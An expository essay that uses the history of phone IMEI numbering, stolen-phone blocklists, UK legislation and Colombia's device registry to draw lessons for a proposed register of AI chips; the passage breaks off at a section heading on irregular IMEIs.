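# Phone IMEI registers and stolen-device blocklists as a precedent for registering AI chips

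## How phones are numbered and how a network blocks one

Every mobile phone carries a 15-digit number, the International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), and since the 1990s network operators and governments have kept databases of these numbers so they can refuse service to stolen, counterfeit or untaxed phones. These databases are probably the nearest thing to a full-scale trial of a register for AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests putting a unique physical identifier on each advanced chip and requiring producers and resellers to report transfers, so that smugglers cannot divert the hardware unnoticed.

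Writers on chip registries have tended to compare them with systems other than phone registers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to how governments account for nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to medicines and satellites, but concedes that AI chips pose problems of their own because factories make millions of them a year, they are easy to carry, and they have many civilian uses. Phones share those traits, and thieves, counterfeiters and smugglers have been trying to get around phone registers for about twenty-five years.

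### The fifteen digits

A phone on a mobile network has two identifying numbers. The IMSI, stored on the SIM card, identifies the subscriber so that the operator knows whom to bill. The IMEI identifies the handset and stays the same when the owner changes the SIM. The IMEI standard was written by 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that sets the specifications for mobile networks, and is published in Europe by the standards institute ETSI. According to the standard, *International Mobile station Equipment Identities (IMEI)* (2022), the main purpose of the IMEI is to let operators act against stolen equipment and equipment they can no longer tolerate on the network for technical reasons.

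The first eight digits of an IMEI are the Type Allocation Code (TAC), which identifies the make and model. The next six are a serial number within that code. One code therefore covers a million devices, and a popular model needs several. Apple's iPhone 5S used more than a dozen. 3GPP's *International Mobile Station Equipment Identity, Software Version Number and Permanent Equipment Identifier* requires manufacturers to assign the serial numbers in sequence, so anyone who has seen one genuine IMEI can make a good guess at thousands of others.

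The fifteenth digit is a check digit, calculated from the other fourteen with the Luhn formula, which payment cards also use. For the number 49015420-323751, the formula doubles every second digit from the left, adds together the digits of any two-digit result, and then adds up the whole row.

| Step | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
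| Every second digit doubled | 4 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Amount added | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The total is 52. The check digit is the number that brings the total up to the next multiple of ten. Here it is 8, so the full IMEI is 490154203237518.

If a clerk taking down this number over the telephone types a 1 in place of the 7, the doubled digit contributes 2 instead of 5. The total drops to 49, which requires a check digit of 1. The clerk has typed 8, so the software rejects the entry. ETSI describes this use of the check digit, with the example of customers reporting stolen phones to an operator's service desk.

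The check digit does nothing to stop a forger, because the formula is public and uses no secret. Someone who wants a new number can change the last serial digit from 1 to 2, find that the total is now 54, and write 6 at the end. The result, 490154203237526, passes the test. The network also never runs the test on a phone that is trying to connect, because the phone does not transmit the check digit when the network checks its IMEI.

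### Who hands out the codes

In the 1990s an IMEI began with a six-digit Type Approval Code, which showed that a national body had approved the model, followed by two digits for the factory. A European directive on radio equipment ended the link between IMEIs and official approval in April 2000, and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, took over allocating the codes. In 2004 the industry appointed the GSMA Global Decimal Administrator, the only recognised source of IMEI number ranges. That same year, a single eight-digit Type Allocation Code replaced the approval code and the factory digits.

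An allocation is therefore much weaker evidence than an approval used to be. Paul Gosden, who worked in the GSMA's numbering administration, wrote in a letter confirming the code of a Quectel modem that "evidence of regulatory compliance is not required for an IMEI allocation." A valid code shows that a registered company asked for it and described a product, but not that anyone has tested the product.

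The GSMA requires the company whose brand goes on the device, not a firm that builds phones for another brand, to apply for a code. The brand owner first registers its brand, then files an online request for each model. According to the GSMA's *IMEI Database* page, the request includes the manufacturer's name, the device models and selected technical capabilities, such as the frequency bands the device supports. The GSMA validates these details before a code is issued, usually within 48 hours of an online application.

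The GSMA appoints organisations called reporting bodies to process applications and issue codes on its behalf. They include the British Approvals Board for Telecommunications (BABT) and the American trade association CTIA. The first two digits of a code show which body issued it. Codes that begin with 35 or 98 come from BABT, 01 from CTIA and 86 from the Chinese body TAF.

Each model needs its own code, and a company may not reuse the code of a discontinued model. It also can't change the brand or model name on a code after issue, except to correct typing errors. The GSMA tightened its controls on later edits after seeing more applicants change the details of codes it had already processed, at a time when it said IMEI fraud was growing. Without that restriction, a company could have obtained a code for one product and relabelled it for another, and every operator relying on the database would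 have misidentified the device.

IMEI allocation is governed by GSMA's *TS.06 v28.1 IMEI Allocation and Approval Process* (2025), whose overriding principles are preserving the stock of numbers, preventing duplicates and maintaining security. ETSI's standard forbids any change to the IMEI after final production and requires the number to resist tampering "by any means", whether physical, electrical or through software. The rule covers GSM handset models approved after 1 June 2002, and has applied to later generations from the start of production. But the standard doesn't prescribe a method of protection, and people with the right tools have been rewriting IMEIs for as long as it has existed.

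The same standard also requires the manufacturer to make sure that no two devices within its range share a number, and to keep detailed records of the devices it has made and delivered. The international database lists only the codes that the GSMA has issued and the individual phones that somebody has flagged, so it does not cover every phone. The manufacturers hold the records that would show whether a given serial number ever left a factory, and a network does not consult those records when it checks a phone.

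### What happens when a phone connects

An operator that wants to check phones runs an Equipment Identity Register (EIR), a database its network uses to look up whether a phone with a given IMEI may connect. ITU's *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020), a technical report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the steps of this check in order.

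When the owner switches on a phone with a working SIM, the SIM authenticates itself to the network, regardless of which handset it is in. During the same registration, the network obtains the phone's IMEI. Under 3GPP's *Identification procedure*, the network sends an IDENTITY REQUEST message with a field specifying which identity the phone should send, and the phone replies with its IMEI. The core network sends the IMEI to the EIR, which looks it up and returns a status.

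If the status is acceptable, registration goes ahead. If the IMEI is on the list of banned phones, the network ends the attempt and the user gets an "illegal ME" (mobile equipment) indication. ETSI treats the refusal as equivalent to a failed authentication. The phone cannot make or answer calls or register its location. It can still reach the emergency services, and the standard forbids the network from ending an emergency call because of an IMEI check.

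After a phone passes the check, the network can repeat it when the phone moves to a new area, during a call, and at the periodic location updates that phones make even when idle. An operator may also check every call or message, or only some percentage of them. Each operator decides when and how often to check, and whether to run an EIR at all. ITU therefore says the check happens if the network supports the function and if a register is available.

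The standard defines three lists that an EIR can hold. Phones on the prohibited list get no service. Phones on the tracked list get normal service while the network keeps a record of them, for evaluation or other purposes. The allowed list contains the number series that the operator accepts, and the network can refuse a phone outside those series even if nobody has reported it. Older documents call these the black, grey and white lists, respectively.

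Most of the history of phone registers concerns the choice between a blocklist, which lists the devices to refuse and lets all others through, and a permitted list, which lists the devices to accept and allows the operator to refuse all others. A stolen phone keeps working if it is missing from a blocklist, while an incomplete permitted list cuts off honest customers with unregistered phones, as well as visitors from abroad unless the rules make an exception. A blocklist is easier to start because it can begin empty and grow with each theft report, whereas a country that adopts a permitted list has to decide on the first day what to do about every phone already in use.

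A stricter list also pushes cheats from inventing numbers to copying them. A phone can get past a blocklist with nearly any plausible number, because the list covers few of them. To get past a list of permitted individual devices, it needs a number on that list, and the obvious source is someone else's genuine phone. Copying is worse for bystanders, because an operator that blocks a copied number also cuts off the rightful owner.

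A permitted list can also cover phone models instead of individual devices. The GSMA supplies operators with a list of issued TACs, and an EIR that loads it can reject phones whose first eight digits don't match any model. This blocks counterfeits with unissued codes, but not those that use the code of a real Samsung or Nokia.

Some EIRs also check the SIM, a step that ITU notes is outside the 3GPP standards. The register stores pairs of IMEI and IMSI, and it can override the block on a phone if the phone is used with the SIM that the operator has on record for it. This is most useful when several phones share one IMEI, because the operator can block that IMEI and still serve the customer whose phone had it first. However, the operator has to keep track of which subscriber uses which phone.

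### From a theft report to a foreign network

Suppose a Vodafone UK customer's phone is stolen. The customer calls the operator and reads out the IMEI from the box or invoice. (Dialling *#06# displays it on a phone still in hand.) A phone that takes two SIMs has two IMEIs, and the operator must block each separately. The operator adds the numbers to its own EIR, and the phone stops working on its network, whatever SIM the thief inserts.

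A rival operator's EIR does not yet have this information, so a thief could switch networks. The GSMA Device Registry, formerly the IMEI Database, exists to close that gap. (The GSMA also calls it a Central Equipment Identity Register, a name India's government uses for a separate system.) GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), dated 23 April 2026, contains the current rules and describes a simple exchange of text files.

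Vodafone UK places an upload file in its private directory on the registry. Each line contains an IMEI, or a run of up to 500 consecutive ones, followed by a letter for the list (B for the Block List), a letter for the action (I to insert, R to remove) and a reason code. The code for a theft is 11, "Stolen or Lost". Optional fields can hold a comment and the source of the request, such as the police. One file can hold 30,000 records. The registry processes the file and returns a log of any errors. It compares only the first fourteen digits of each IMEI and ignores the check digit.

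The registry then prepares download files for the other operators, based on the data each has selected in its profile. Once an operator abroad loads the changes into its own EIR, its network rejects the stolen phone the next time the phone tries to register.

The reason codes come in pairs. With few exceptions, an entry made under one code can come off the list only under its partner.

| Reason for blocking | Code to add | Code to remove | Who may use it |
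|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or broken | 10 | 18 (repaired) | Any approved contributor |
| Stolen or lost | 11 | 14 (found) | Any approved contributor |
| Duplicated IMEI | 16 | 20 (unique again) | Any approved contributor |
| Request from a third party, such as the police | 23 | 24 | Blocking operators only |
| Fraudulently obtained from an operator | 26 | 27 | Blocking operators only |
| Court order | 28 | 29 | Blocking operators only |

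Each entry also belongs to whoever made it. If a second operator tries to delete Vodafone's record, the registry ignores the request and logs the error "Record owned by another Contributor". This protects a theft report from dishonest or careless deletion by another operator, but someone who has bought a wrongly listed phone depends on whoever made the entry to correct it.

The registry accepts records of the same IMEI from two contributors. It warns the second contributor that the number is a suspected duplicate, or a known duplicate if somebody has already listed it under code 16, the code for an IMEI that "has been copied into several different mobiles". A suspected duplicate may not be a copied IMEI, since an insurer and an operator might both have reported the same theft. The registry counts the live entries for each IMEI and passes on the total, so that a simple EIR can keep a phone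 blocked until the count reaches zero.

Many more kinds of organization can now report phones to the list than can download it. With the GSMA's approval, manufacturers, insurers, resellers, firms that manage stocks of phones, and network operators that cannot block phones themselves can all report devices. Only operators that are able to keep checking for and blocking phones flagged in more than one country, and have committed to doing so, can download the list. Since 2013, the GSMA has also let a country's operators connect through a shared national register. Prospective buyers of used phones, such as recyclers, can use a separate lookup service, Device Check, to see a phone's status before they pay for it.

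The registry now distributes only two lists, the Block List and the list of issued TACs. It also distributed a shared grey list until the GSMA discontinued it in December 2020, so operators that want to track a suspicious phone without blocking it must now do so on their own.

Network operators, not the registry, block phones. The specification defines the Block List as holding phones that networks "may" block, and the download profile lets each operator choose which entries to take. Code 26, for example, covers phones that a customer obtained by fraud. It depends on national agreements about what counts as fraud, and the GSMA expects operators to ignore other countries' entries under that code. Connecting to the registry is free for the GSMA's operator members, but a stolen phone still works wherever the local networks do not take the list. It also works on Wi-Fi everywhere, since Wi-Fi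 networks do not check IMEIs.

### A stated number and a proven one

Both the SIM and the handset identify themselves when a phone connects, and they do it in very different ways. When an operator issues a SIM, it writes a secret key into the card's chip and keeps a copy in its own systems. To check the SIM, the network sends it a random number, the challenge. The SIM feeds the challenge and its key into a one-way function and sends back the result:

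response = f(secret key, challenge)

The operator performs the same calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the two answers. The key never crosses the radio link. An eavesdropper who records a response cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will be different, and cannot practically work backwards from it to the key. In the original GSM system, the key and the challenge were each 128 bits long and the response was 32 bits. Since 3G, the SIM has also checked that the network is genuine.

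A request for the IMEI contains no challenge, so the correct answer is the same every time. That answer is on the phone's box and often on the sales receipt. 3GPP's handset test, *Identification procedure*, requires a phone to send the IMEI "as stored in the Mobile Equipment" and refers to the result as the identity "claimed" by the device. The network receives whatever number is in the phone's memory, so anyone who can change the memory can change the IMEI that the phone reports.

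A SIM proves its identity with a secret key, but a handset only reports its identity, without proof. Part of the reason must be that an operator issues its own SIMs and can put a key in each. It does not make the phones, and no factory could sensibly share a secret for every handset with every network in the world.

Networks can detect some false IMEIs. According to ITU, a check can expose an IMEI that is all zeros, contains letters, has too few digits, or carries a TAC that the GSMA never issued. An operator can also notice when one IMEI appears with an implausible number of SIMs. ITU acknowledges that detection is hard when a phone's new IMEI carries the TAC of its own make and model. If no other phone is using that IMEI, the network has very little evidence that it is false. Such an IMEI is easy to pick because serial numbers are sequential.

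ITU's report describes how public-key cryptography could avoid the problem of shared secrets. Many manufacturers already put a private key into each device at the factory. The manufacturer would record the IMEI alongside it and issue a certificate binding the IMEI to the matching public key. When the phone connected, the EIR would check the blocklist for the IMEI, then send the phone a random number to sign. The network would verify the signature against the certificate for that IMEI. A phone with a copied IMEI would fail because it would lack the matching private key. No network would need to hold any secret belonging to the phone.

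Nobody had put this test into practice when ITU published the report in 2020, and ITU noted that the industry would first have to make it a condition of access. A network that required signatures would have to either reject every older phone that could not produce one or exempt them all, and the exemption would let a thief make a new phone pass for an old one. Without such a test, the EIR can only compare a phone's number with a list. It cannot check whether the phone left the factory with that number, so changing the number in a blocked phone's memory is enough to get it back on the network.

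## 2001 to 2010: reprogrammed phones and the first attempts to protect the number

In the 1990s, changing a handset's identifying number was legal in Britain, and criminals were already doing it to analogue phones. *The Prevention of Mobile Phone Theft* (Mailley, 2011), a doctoral thesis based partly on meetings with police, officials and the phone industry, reports a 1995 estimate by Parliament's science office that 12,000 to 15,000 analogue phones were stolen each month, and perhaps another 1,000 digital ones. *Mobile Phone Theft* (Harrington and Mayhew, 2001), a study for the Home Office, estimated that 710,000 phones were stolen a year, about four times the 1995 rate.

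Neither operators nor insurers had consolidated figures, so Harrington and Mayhew combined four sources.

| Source | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Crime Survey | Adults in England and Wales | About 470,000 thefts and attempts a year |
| Records of six police forces | Reported incidents, scaled up to England and Wales | About 330,000 thefts and attempts a year |
| On Track school survey | 15,000 pupils aged 11 to 15, all in deprived areas | 12% were victims, implying 550,000 thefts a year from children |
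| MORI school survey | Just over 5,000 pupils aged 11 to 16 | 5% were victims |

The estimate of 710,000 stolen phones gave less weight to the On Track survey because its schools were unrepresentative. If the adult survey figure went into the total unchanged, about a third of the total comes from what schoolchildren told interviewers. The Home Office minister Hazel Blears later called it the department's best estimate for 2000–01, including unreported thefts, according to *Mobile Phones* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The estimate is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but it does not show how many of the phones went back into use, or where.

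Phone robberies alarmed UK ministers. The share of robberies in which the thief took a phone rose from 8% in 1998–99 to 28% in 2000–01, although about two-thirds of stolen phones were taken while unattended. In early 2002, the government pressed all the networks to block stolen handsets. Vodafone and BT Cellnet refused. BT Cellnet argued that up to 10% of IMEIs were duplicates, so blocking a stolen phone would also cut off innocent customers. Nokia replied that duplicates were rare, and Sony Ericsson said it never issued any. The two networks gave way, and in November 2002 all the UK operators launched a shared blocklist with the GSMA, as Pinsent Masons' *Database to block use of stolen mobiles* reported at the time. A confidential industry review in 2005 found very few duplicates apart from some easily recognised numbers on goods-tracking devices.

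### Why the number could be changed

When the standards bodies banned changes to the IMEI in November 1999, manufacturers did not yet have the technology to secure the number effectively, according to GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025), a history of the industry's efforts. In many phones, nothing tied the software to that particular device's hardware, so data copied from one handset, including the IMEI, would work in another.

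Manufacturers also needed a way to write the number themselves. Some countries, including Turkey and China, required a phone to keep its original identity after a repair, so an authorised repairer had to program the old IMEI into the mended handset. Manufacturers controlled the tools for this, and some allowed their use only in secure regional repair centres. But some phones had back doors that let service staff change the number easily, and outsiders found and exploited them, as GSMA's *IMEI Security Technical Design Principles* (2016) acknowledges.

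The separate trade in removing SIM locks did much to spread the skills needed to change IMEIs. Operators sold handsets below cost and locked them to their own SIM cards until they had recovered the subsidy. Many customers were willing to pay to have the lock removed early, and from the late 1990s the work was extremely lucrative. Many of the people who did it had started out hacking car radios. While working out how to remove a SIM lock, they often found a way to rewrite the IMEI too. Criminal groups working across several countries built these techniques into hardware boxes that repair shops and market stalls could use with little skill, and protected the software to guard their hacks. Much of the money behind IMEI tampering therefore probably came from people who owned their phones and wanted to change networks.

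Criminals also targeted service centres, factories and design offices to steal programming tools and the private keys that manufacturers used to sign genuine software. Some manufacturers had ordered more IMEIs than they needed to hide each model's sales from competitors. This left blocks of valid numbers that no phone was using. Panasonic told Mailley that it had cut its surplus and begun picking serial numbers at random within each block, although the standard calls for sequential numbering.

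### The 2002 Act

Britain responded with the *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002*, which came into force on 4 October 2002. Section 1 makes it an offence to change a phone's unique identifier or interfere with how the identifier works. Under section 2, a person commits an offence by possessing equipment for doing this with the intention of using it unlawfully, or by supplying or offering it to someone they know or believe has that intention. The maximum penalty for each offence is five years in prison, a fine, or both.

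The Act exempts the manufacturer and anyone with the manufacturer's written consent, so authorised repairers can still rewrite IMEIs. Neither the phone's owner nor the state can give that consent.

Police soon found the tools offences hard to prove. The equipment that rewrote an IMEI also removed SIM locks, which the Act did not forbid, so a stallholder could say he kept it for unlocking. Unless officers saw someone alter a number, they struggled to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Members of the House of Lords had foreseen this problem when they first considered the bill. In 2005, the government included a clause in its Violent Crime Reduction Bill to close the gap. The amended Act also makes it an offence to offer or agree to change an IMEI, or to arrange for someone else to do it. An officer posing as a customer could now build a case on the stallholder's agreement alone.

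Blears told Parliament that by July 2003 the Home Office and police knew of three prosecutions, all ending in convictions (Hansard, 2003). In November she still had no central court figures, but reported several arrests and charges. The National Mobile Phone Crime Unit, a police unit set up in 2003, told Mailley that the amendment had made prosecutions easier to bring but that successful ones remained rare. The unit's difficulties in gathering evidence are a more likely explanation for the low count than deterrence.

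Ghana adopted the section 1 offence almost word for word in its *Electronic Communications Act, 2008*, as published by ICT Policy Africa, but few other governments followed. In 2016, the GSMA said that known developers of IMEI attacks were based in the United States, Israel, India and Eastern Europe. British law could punish a stallholder who bought a reprogramming box, but it would seldom reach the people who designed it.

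### Nine design principles

On 27 February 2004, the GSMA and the major handset manufacturers agreed on nine principles for protecting the IMEI. The GSMA had drawn them up with EICTA, the European trade association for technology manufacturers. The British government had helped persuade the six main suppliers to the British market to sign. GSMA's *Security Principles Related to Handset Theft* (2012) contains the original text, which sets out the following principles for manufacturers.

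| Principle | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Software integrity | Detect altered software, block attempts to bypass protection, and log attempts at alteration |
| 2. Stored code and data | Protect the IMEI all the way from memory to the radio signal |
| 3. Copying between phones | Tie data to one handset's hardware so that it will not work in another |
| 4. External attack | Keep code and secrets out of reach of anyone who connects to the phone |
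| 5. Old software | Prevent a return to an earlier version with known weaknesses |
| 6. Tampering | Detect attempts to change the IMEI, and possibly disable the phone |
| 7. Software quality | Make sensitive functions behave predictably whatever input they receive |
| 8. Hidden menus | Keep hidden service menus away from the IMEI |
| 9. Swapped parts | Stop people from replacing the memory chips |

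The fourth principle comes with a warning against having phones check new software with the same secret key the manufacturer uses to approve it. An attacker who extracts that key from one handset can approve their own software for every phone that shares it. The GSMA and EICTA recommended public-key signatures instead, because the phone then holds only the key for checking signatures, and that key cannot be used to create them.

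The rule against going back to old software was strict enough to inconvenience honest companies. The text gives the example of an operator that has 10,000 phones in its stores and finds that their latest software misspells its name. Restoring the previous version would be the quickest fix, but the GSMA and EICTA asked the manufacturer to release the old software again under a new, higher version number, so that the phone never had to accept a downgrade.

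Swapping chips took more effort than changing software, but it was worth the trouble for an expensive handset. Attackers had been known to remove a memory chip that could be written only once and solder in another that they had already programmed. Under the text, manufacturers are asked to prevent such swaps if they have no software protection against cloning.

The principles set out what manufacturers should protect but left the method to them, so as not to stifle innovation. An annex included a form where each company could enter the date by which it expected to meet each principle. There was no penalty for missing a date.

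The evidence on early results is mixed. Panasonic said its security had improved greatly, and MICAF, the British phone industry's crime forum, said police had to use very old models to set up stings. Phonesec, a French company that looked for IMEI attacks online and checked whether they worked, recorded about twice as many in the first nine months or so of 2005 as in the same period of 2004. Mailley took this to mean that a growing share of IMEIs had been altered. But Phonesec counted security breaches, not altered phones, and one breach might have affected a single model or a manufacturer's whole range.

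### Reporting a weak model

The GSMA and EICTA also set up a confidential procedure for correcting phone models with weak IMEI protection. GSMA's *IMEI Weakness Reporting and Correction Process* (2007) describes how it worked.

An operator, or an agent appointed by the GSMA, first reports that someone can change the IMEI on a model still in production. The GSMA's fraud and security staff assess the evidence and whether anyone could exploit the weakness on a commercial scale. If the report looks sound, they send it to a named contact at the manufacturer with any tools or software that demonstrate the attack, or with a hacked handset if they have none.

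The manufacturer then has 42 calendar days to respond. It must propose a fix, estimate when phones with better protection will leave the factory, and identify any of its other models that use the same protection. If it needs a hacked handset to investigate, the 42 days start when the handset arrives, or ten working days after the report at the latest. The GSMA may have its agent test the fix, and it reopens the case if someone defeats the fix. If the manufacturer misses the deadline or does not make the promised repair, the GSMA tells the operators connected to its database about the weakness, and they may take "proportionate" action.

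That threat had some force, because operators were the manufacturers' biggest customers. But a manufacturer's declaration of participation was not legally binding. The manufacturer did not have to fix a model whose production had stopped or would stop soon, with three months given as a reasonable period. Fixes were for phones that had not yet left the factory, so people who already owned the model kept the weak version. The manufacturer also did not have to investigate if an operator had seen only the same IMEI in use by several subscribers, without physical evidence of an attack, because the duplicates might have been another company's phones.

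By the time of the GSMA's *IMEI Security Weakness Reporting and Correction Process* (2016), people other than operators could report a weakness, and manufacturers had to say when a better version would be "available" rather than when it would leave the factory. The deadline and the exemption for discontinued models stayed the same. The GSMA says the process improved security overall and that some leading manufacturers were willing to fix the problems it reported. It refused to give Mailley the underlying figures, which it considered commercially sensitive.

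### The charter and its test

Better-protected IMEIs were of little use if operators did not block stolen phones. In 2005, MICAF commissioned a test in which the firm System Concepts reported 22 phones per operator as stolen. Five days later, four of the six operators had failed to block a third of them, and Vodafone had failed to block two-thirds. The newest network, 3, had blocked 20 of its 22.

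The following July, after ministers had called in the industry, MICAF and the operators launched a charter promising to block 80% of stolen phones on all five UK networks within 48 hours of a report. The Home Secretary pledged £1.35 million for the police phone-crime unit (Howell, *New partnership to combat mobile phone theft*, 2006). Crime figures published the week before had shown an 8% rise in robberies, which the government blamed on muggers targeting phones and other gadgets (Reuters, *Britain plans crackdown on mobile phone theft*, 2006).

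In 2007, System Concepts tested the operators again for MICAF, and all five passed. MICAF also published figures from a September round of tests in which every phone was blocked on its own network within a day and 98% on all networks within 48 hours, according to Comms Business' *100 stolen phones blocked in 24h*. If those results reflected ordinary service, the operators had improved greatly since 2005.

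Mailley gives several reasons to doubt the 2007 test. The operators knew about it and could have taken special care while it ran. The time limits were also loose. If a phone could still make a call 24 hours after the report, the tester made up to nine more attempts at least half an hour apart, and the phone passed if the last attempt failed. A phone could therefore pass the 24-hour test while still working more than 28 hours after the report. If the last call went through, the tester contacted MICAF, which was paying for the test, and waited for instructions.

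The targets were also weaker than the public promise. The test of blocking on other networks counted only phones whose details had reached the shared list within 24 hours. If an operator listed 80% of its stolen phones and a rival blocked 80% of those, they would meet both targets, but the rival would be blocking only 64% of the phones reported stolen.

Jack Wraith, MICAF's chairman, told Mailley in 2006 that the number of phones on the blocklist had not risen significantly since the charter. He said operators had since 2003 been blocking stolen phones as customers reported them, which is hard to reconcile with MICAF's own 2005 test. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (2015), Farrell, who had supervised Mailley's thesis, called for an independent evaluation by testers posing as ordinary customers, with each network's results made public. He also thought the target should have been 100%.

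The effect on theft is even harder to isolate. In London police records, phone thefts had fallen back to about their 2001 level by 2007, but nobody knows how much of the fall was due to blocking. Mailley, Whitehead and Farrell (2006), in *Progress and prospects in the prevention of mobile phone theft*, thought it likely that total thefts had held steady or risen while the risk to each owner had fallen, since subscriptions had doubled in five or six years.

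### How many phones had a new number?

The best-known estimate of how many British phones had altered IMEIs comes from a 2008 study by Kaplankiran and colleagues. Farrell, citing the study, writes that at least 5%, and perhaps 8%, of phones in use in the UK were reprogrammed. Mailley, who worked on the study, puts the figure at about 5% of the phones examined.

The researchers checked phones in the lost property of the Loughborough police and Loughborough University. They compared the IMEI each phone displayed with the one printed on its label, usually under the battery. A mismatch meant someone had altered the phone. They treated a missing or defaced label as suspicious but not conclusive. They also stopped people in the street and asked to check their phones.

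This was a sensible way to look for a kind of tampering that operators could not easily detect, but the sample is weak evidence about the whole country. Lost property in one town is not a random sample of phones. An altered phone may be more likely to go unclaimed, since a person who bought it from a thief has reason not to ask the police for it back. In the street, people who suspected that their phones were stolen could decline the check. The comparison can also give the wrong result. A repairer who puts a phone's electronics into another phone's case creates a mismatch without changing the IMEI, and a careful forger can print a label that matches an altered IMEI.

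Farrell infers from the estimate that millions of stolen phones were in circulation. The UK had about 70 million mobile subscriptions in 2007. Assuming one phone per subscription, 5% would be 3.5 million altered handsets and 8% would be 5.6 million. At 710,000 thefts a year, reaching those totals would take about five to eight years, even if every stolen phone was altered and none were exported or broken up for parts. Some of the altered phones may never have been stolen, or the sample may have overrepresented altered phones. The study is good evidence that tampering was common enough to find in a small English town, but the national percentage is little more than a guess.

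### Regional Theft Guard

A thief who could sell a stolen phone abroad did not need to change its IMEI. A British government announcement, *Crackdown on stolen mobile phones*, stated that operators were blocking 90% of handsets reported stolen within 48 hours. It added that the phones still worked overseas and that recycling firms were exporting many of the handsets they bought. The GSMA and EICTA had recognized early on that some networks would never join the international database. They proposed a mechanism called Regional Theft Guard, which would make a stolen phone useless even where no operator checked its IMEI.

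Under the first version of the proposal, a phone would accept SIM cards only from operators in one territory, usually a single country. A phone stolen in London would not work with a Nigerian SIM, even if the Nigerian network had no blocklist. The GSMA and EICTA insisted that any solution must not restrict legitimate use, the free movement of handsets or competition. Those conditions were hard to meet because a customer might move abroad or sell the phone to someone in another country, and somebody would then have to be able to unlock it.

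The industry studied several designs between about 2005 and 2008, three of them in full. It dropped the idea because any of them would have needed back doors, which criminals could exploit. The GSMA also saw a high risk of collusion, for example between a thief and a phone shop employee. Even honest staff would have struggled to decide whom to help, because it was hard to prove which operator or person a phone belonged to, and therefore whether it was stolen. The plan resembled the SIM lock, which a well-organised trade was already removing for a fee.

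Most phones of the period had no internet connection and few could receive software updates over the air, so a manufacturer could not easily contact a phone after selling it. Smartphones made this contact easier, and from 2013 manufacturers could tie a phone to its owner's online account instead of to a country.

### Protection moves into the hardware

The work on IMEIs had a more lasting effect on phone design. Between 2006 and 2010, the Open Mobile Terminal Platform (OMTP), an industry group founded by mobile operators, published two sets of security recommendations, TR0 and TR1. TR0 described a basic trusted environment for a handset, and TR1 a more advanced one. According to the GSMA, they greatly improved hardware security and are the basis of the protections in today's phones.

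The best-known result is the trusted execution environment, a part of the phone's processor that runs sensitive code separately from the main operating system. Neither ordinary apps nor the operating system can read its memory, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. The phone can keep cryptographic keys there and use them without revealing them. This gave manufacturers a practical way to meet several of the nine principles, because the code and data that protect the IMEI no longer had to be accessible to every program on the phone. By 2012, Samsung was selling the Galaxy S3 and Note II with a commercial version called MobiCore.

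Attackers also adapted, moving from removing SIM locks to breaking the restrictions on smartphone operating systems. They developed ways to assemble an attack from fragments of a phone's own legitimate code. In 2015, Farrell still found web pages with instructions for changing the IMEI on some iPhones, though he noted that this had become harder on phones that stored the number in a chip that could not be rewritten.

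Better hardware could protect only the phone that contained it. Someone could still copy a well-protected phone's IMEI onto a cheap, badly protected one, and the operator would have to work out which phone was genuine.

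## 2011 to the early 2020s: Colombia's lists of permitted and banned phones

In 2011 Colombia set out to list every phone allowed on its networks and each phone's owner. In principle, this makes a copied IMEI easier to catch, because the number will already be registered to someone. The regulator, its consultants and its critics have since published more about this scheme than has been published about most other countries' schemes.

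By 2011 around 400 people in Colombia had died for reasons connected with phone theft, according to *A tracker in your pocket*, an article by the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, and the death of a priest in Bogotá that year put the government under pressure to act. The number of thefts was much less certain. The telecoms regulator, the Comisión de Regulación de Comunicaciones (CRC), relied on an operators' estimate of 2.1 million stolen phones in 2009 and on police records showing an increase of 900,000 by the end of 2010, as CRC (2021) later explained in written answers about the scheme. But the police crime database has only about 32,000 phone thefts for 2011, according to Fundación Karisma's *A Tracker in your Pocket*, the English summary of a longer report, so most victims evidently never went to the police.

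A decree of 19 May 2011 ordered operators to block phones reported stolen or lost, and required both a blocklist and a permitted list. A security law approved in June made it a crime to reprogram, relabel or modify a phone's IMEI to get round the lists, and required the databases to be running by 1 January 2012. CRC then wrote the technical rules in its *Resolución No. 3128 de 2011* (2011). Others had already settled the scheme, so CRC could choose only between technical variants of it. Castañeda (2020) points out in *Ensayo y error*, an evaluation written for Karisma, that CRC did not estimate how much any of these variants would reduce theft.

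### Two lists, each kept in two places

Colombia's blocklist works much like Britain's, but its list of permitted phones was new. Importers register the IMEIs of new phones when the phones clear customs. People who bring a phone home from a trip or order one by post have to register it themselves with their operator.

Operators also had to record who used each phone. Their copies of the permitted list contain the IMEI, the SIM's own number, the telephone number, and the owner's name, identity document, address and contact telephone, according to CRC (2022), a reply to questions from Peru's regulator. A rule announced by CRC (2012) gave prepaid customers until 1 October 2012 to update the personal data attached to their phones. The original resolution also required operators to be able to block a phone used with a SIM other than the one registered for it.

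Each list has a central copy and a working copy at every operator. The operators chose a private company, Informática El Corte Inglés, and pay it under contract to run the central database. The copies must match. For example, when an operator lifts a block and reports it to the central database, all the other networks must unblock the phone within 25 minutes of the report. Police and customs officers can also consult the central database.

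The permitted list soon became much larger than the stock of phones in use. By the end of 2017 operators and importers had added about 180 million IMEIs, according to figures that the operators' association, Asomóvil, gave Castañeda. Colombia then had about 62 million mobile lines. Some of the surplus comes from phones with two SIM slots, which count twice, and from unsold stock in shops, but much of it must come from phones that people have thrown away. The database totals count every IMEI added, so they do not show how many belong to phones that still work. An IMEI from a discarded phone is close to ideal for a forger who needs a number on the permitted list.

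### Five kinds of irregular IMEI

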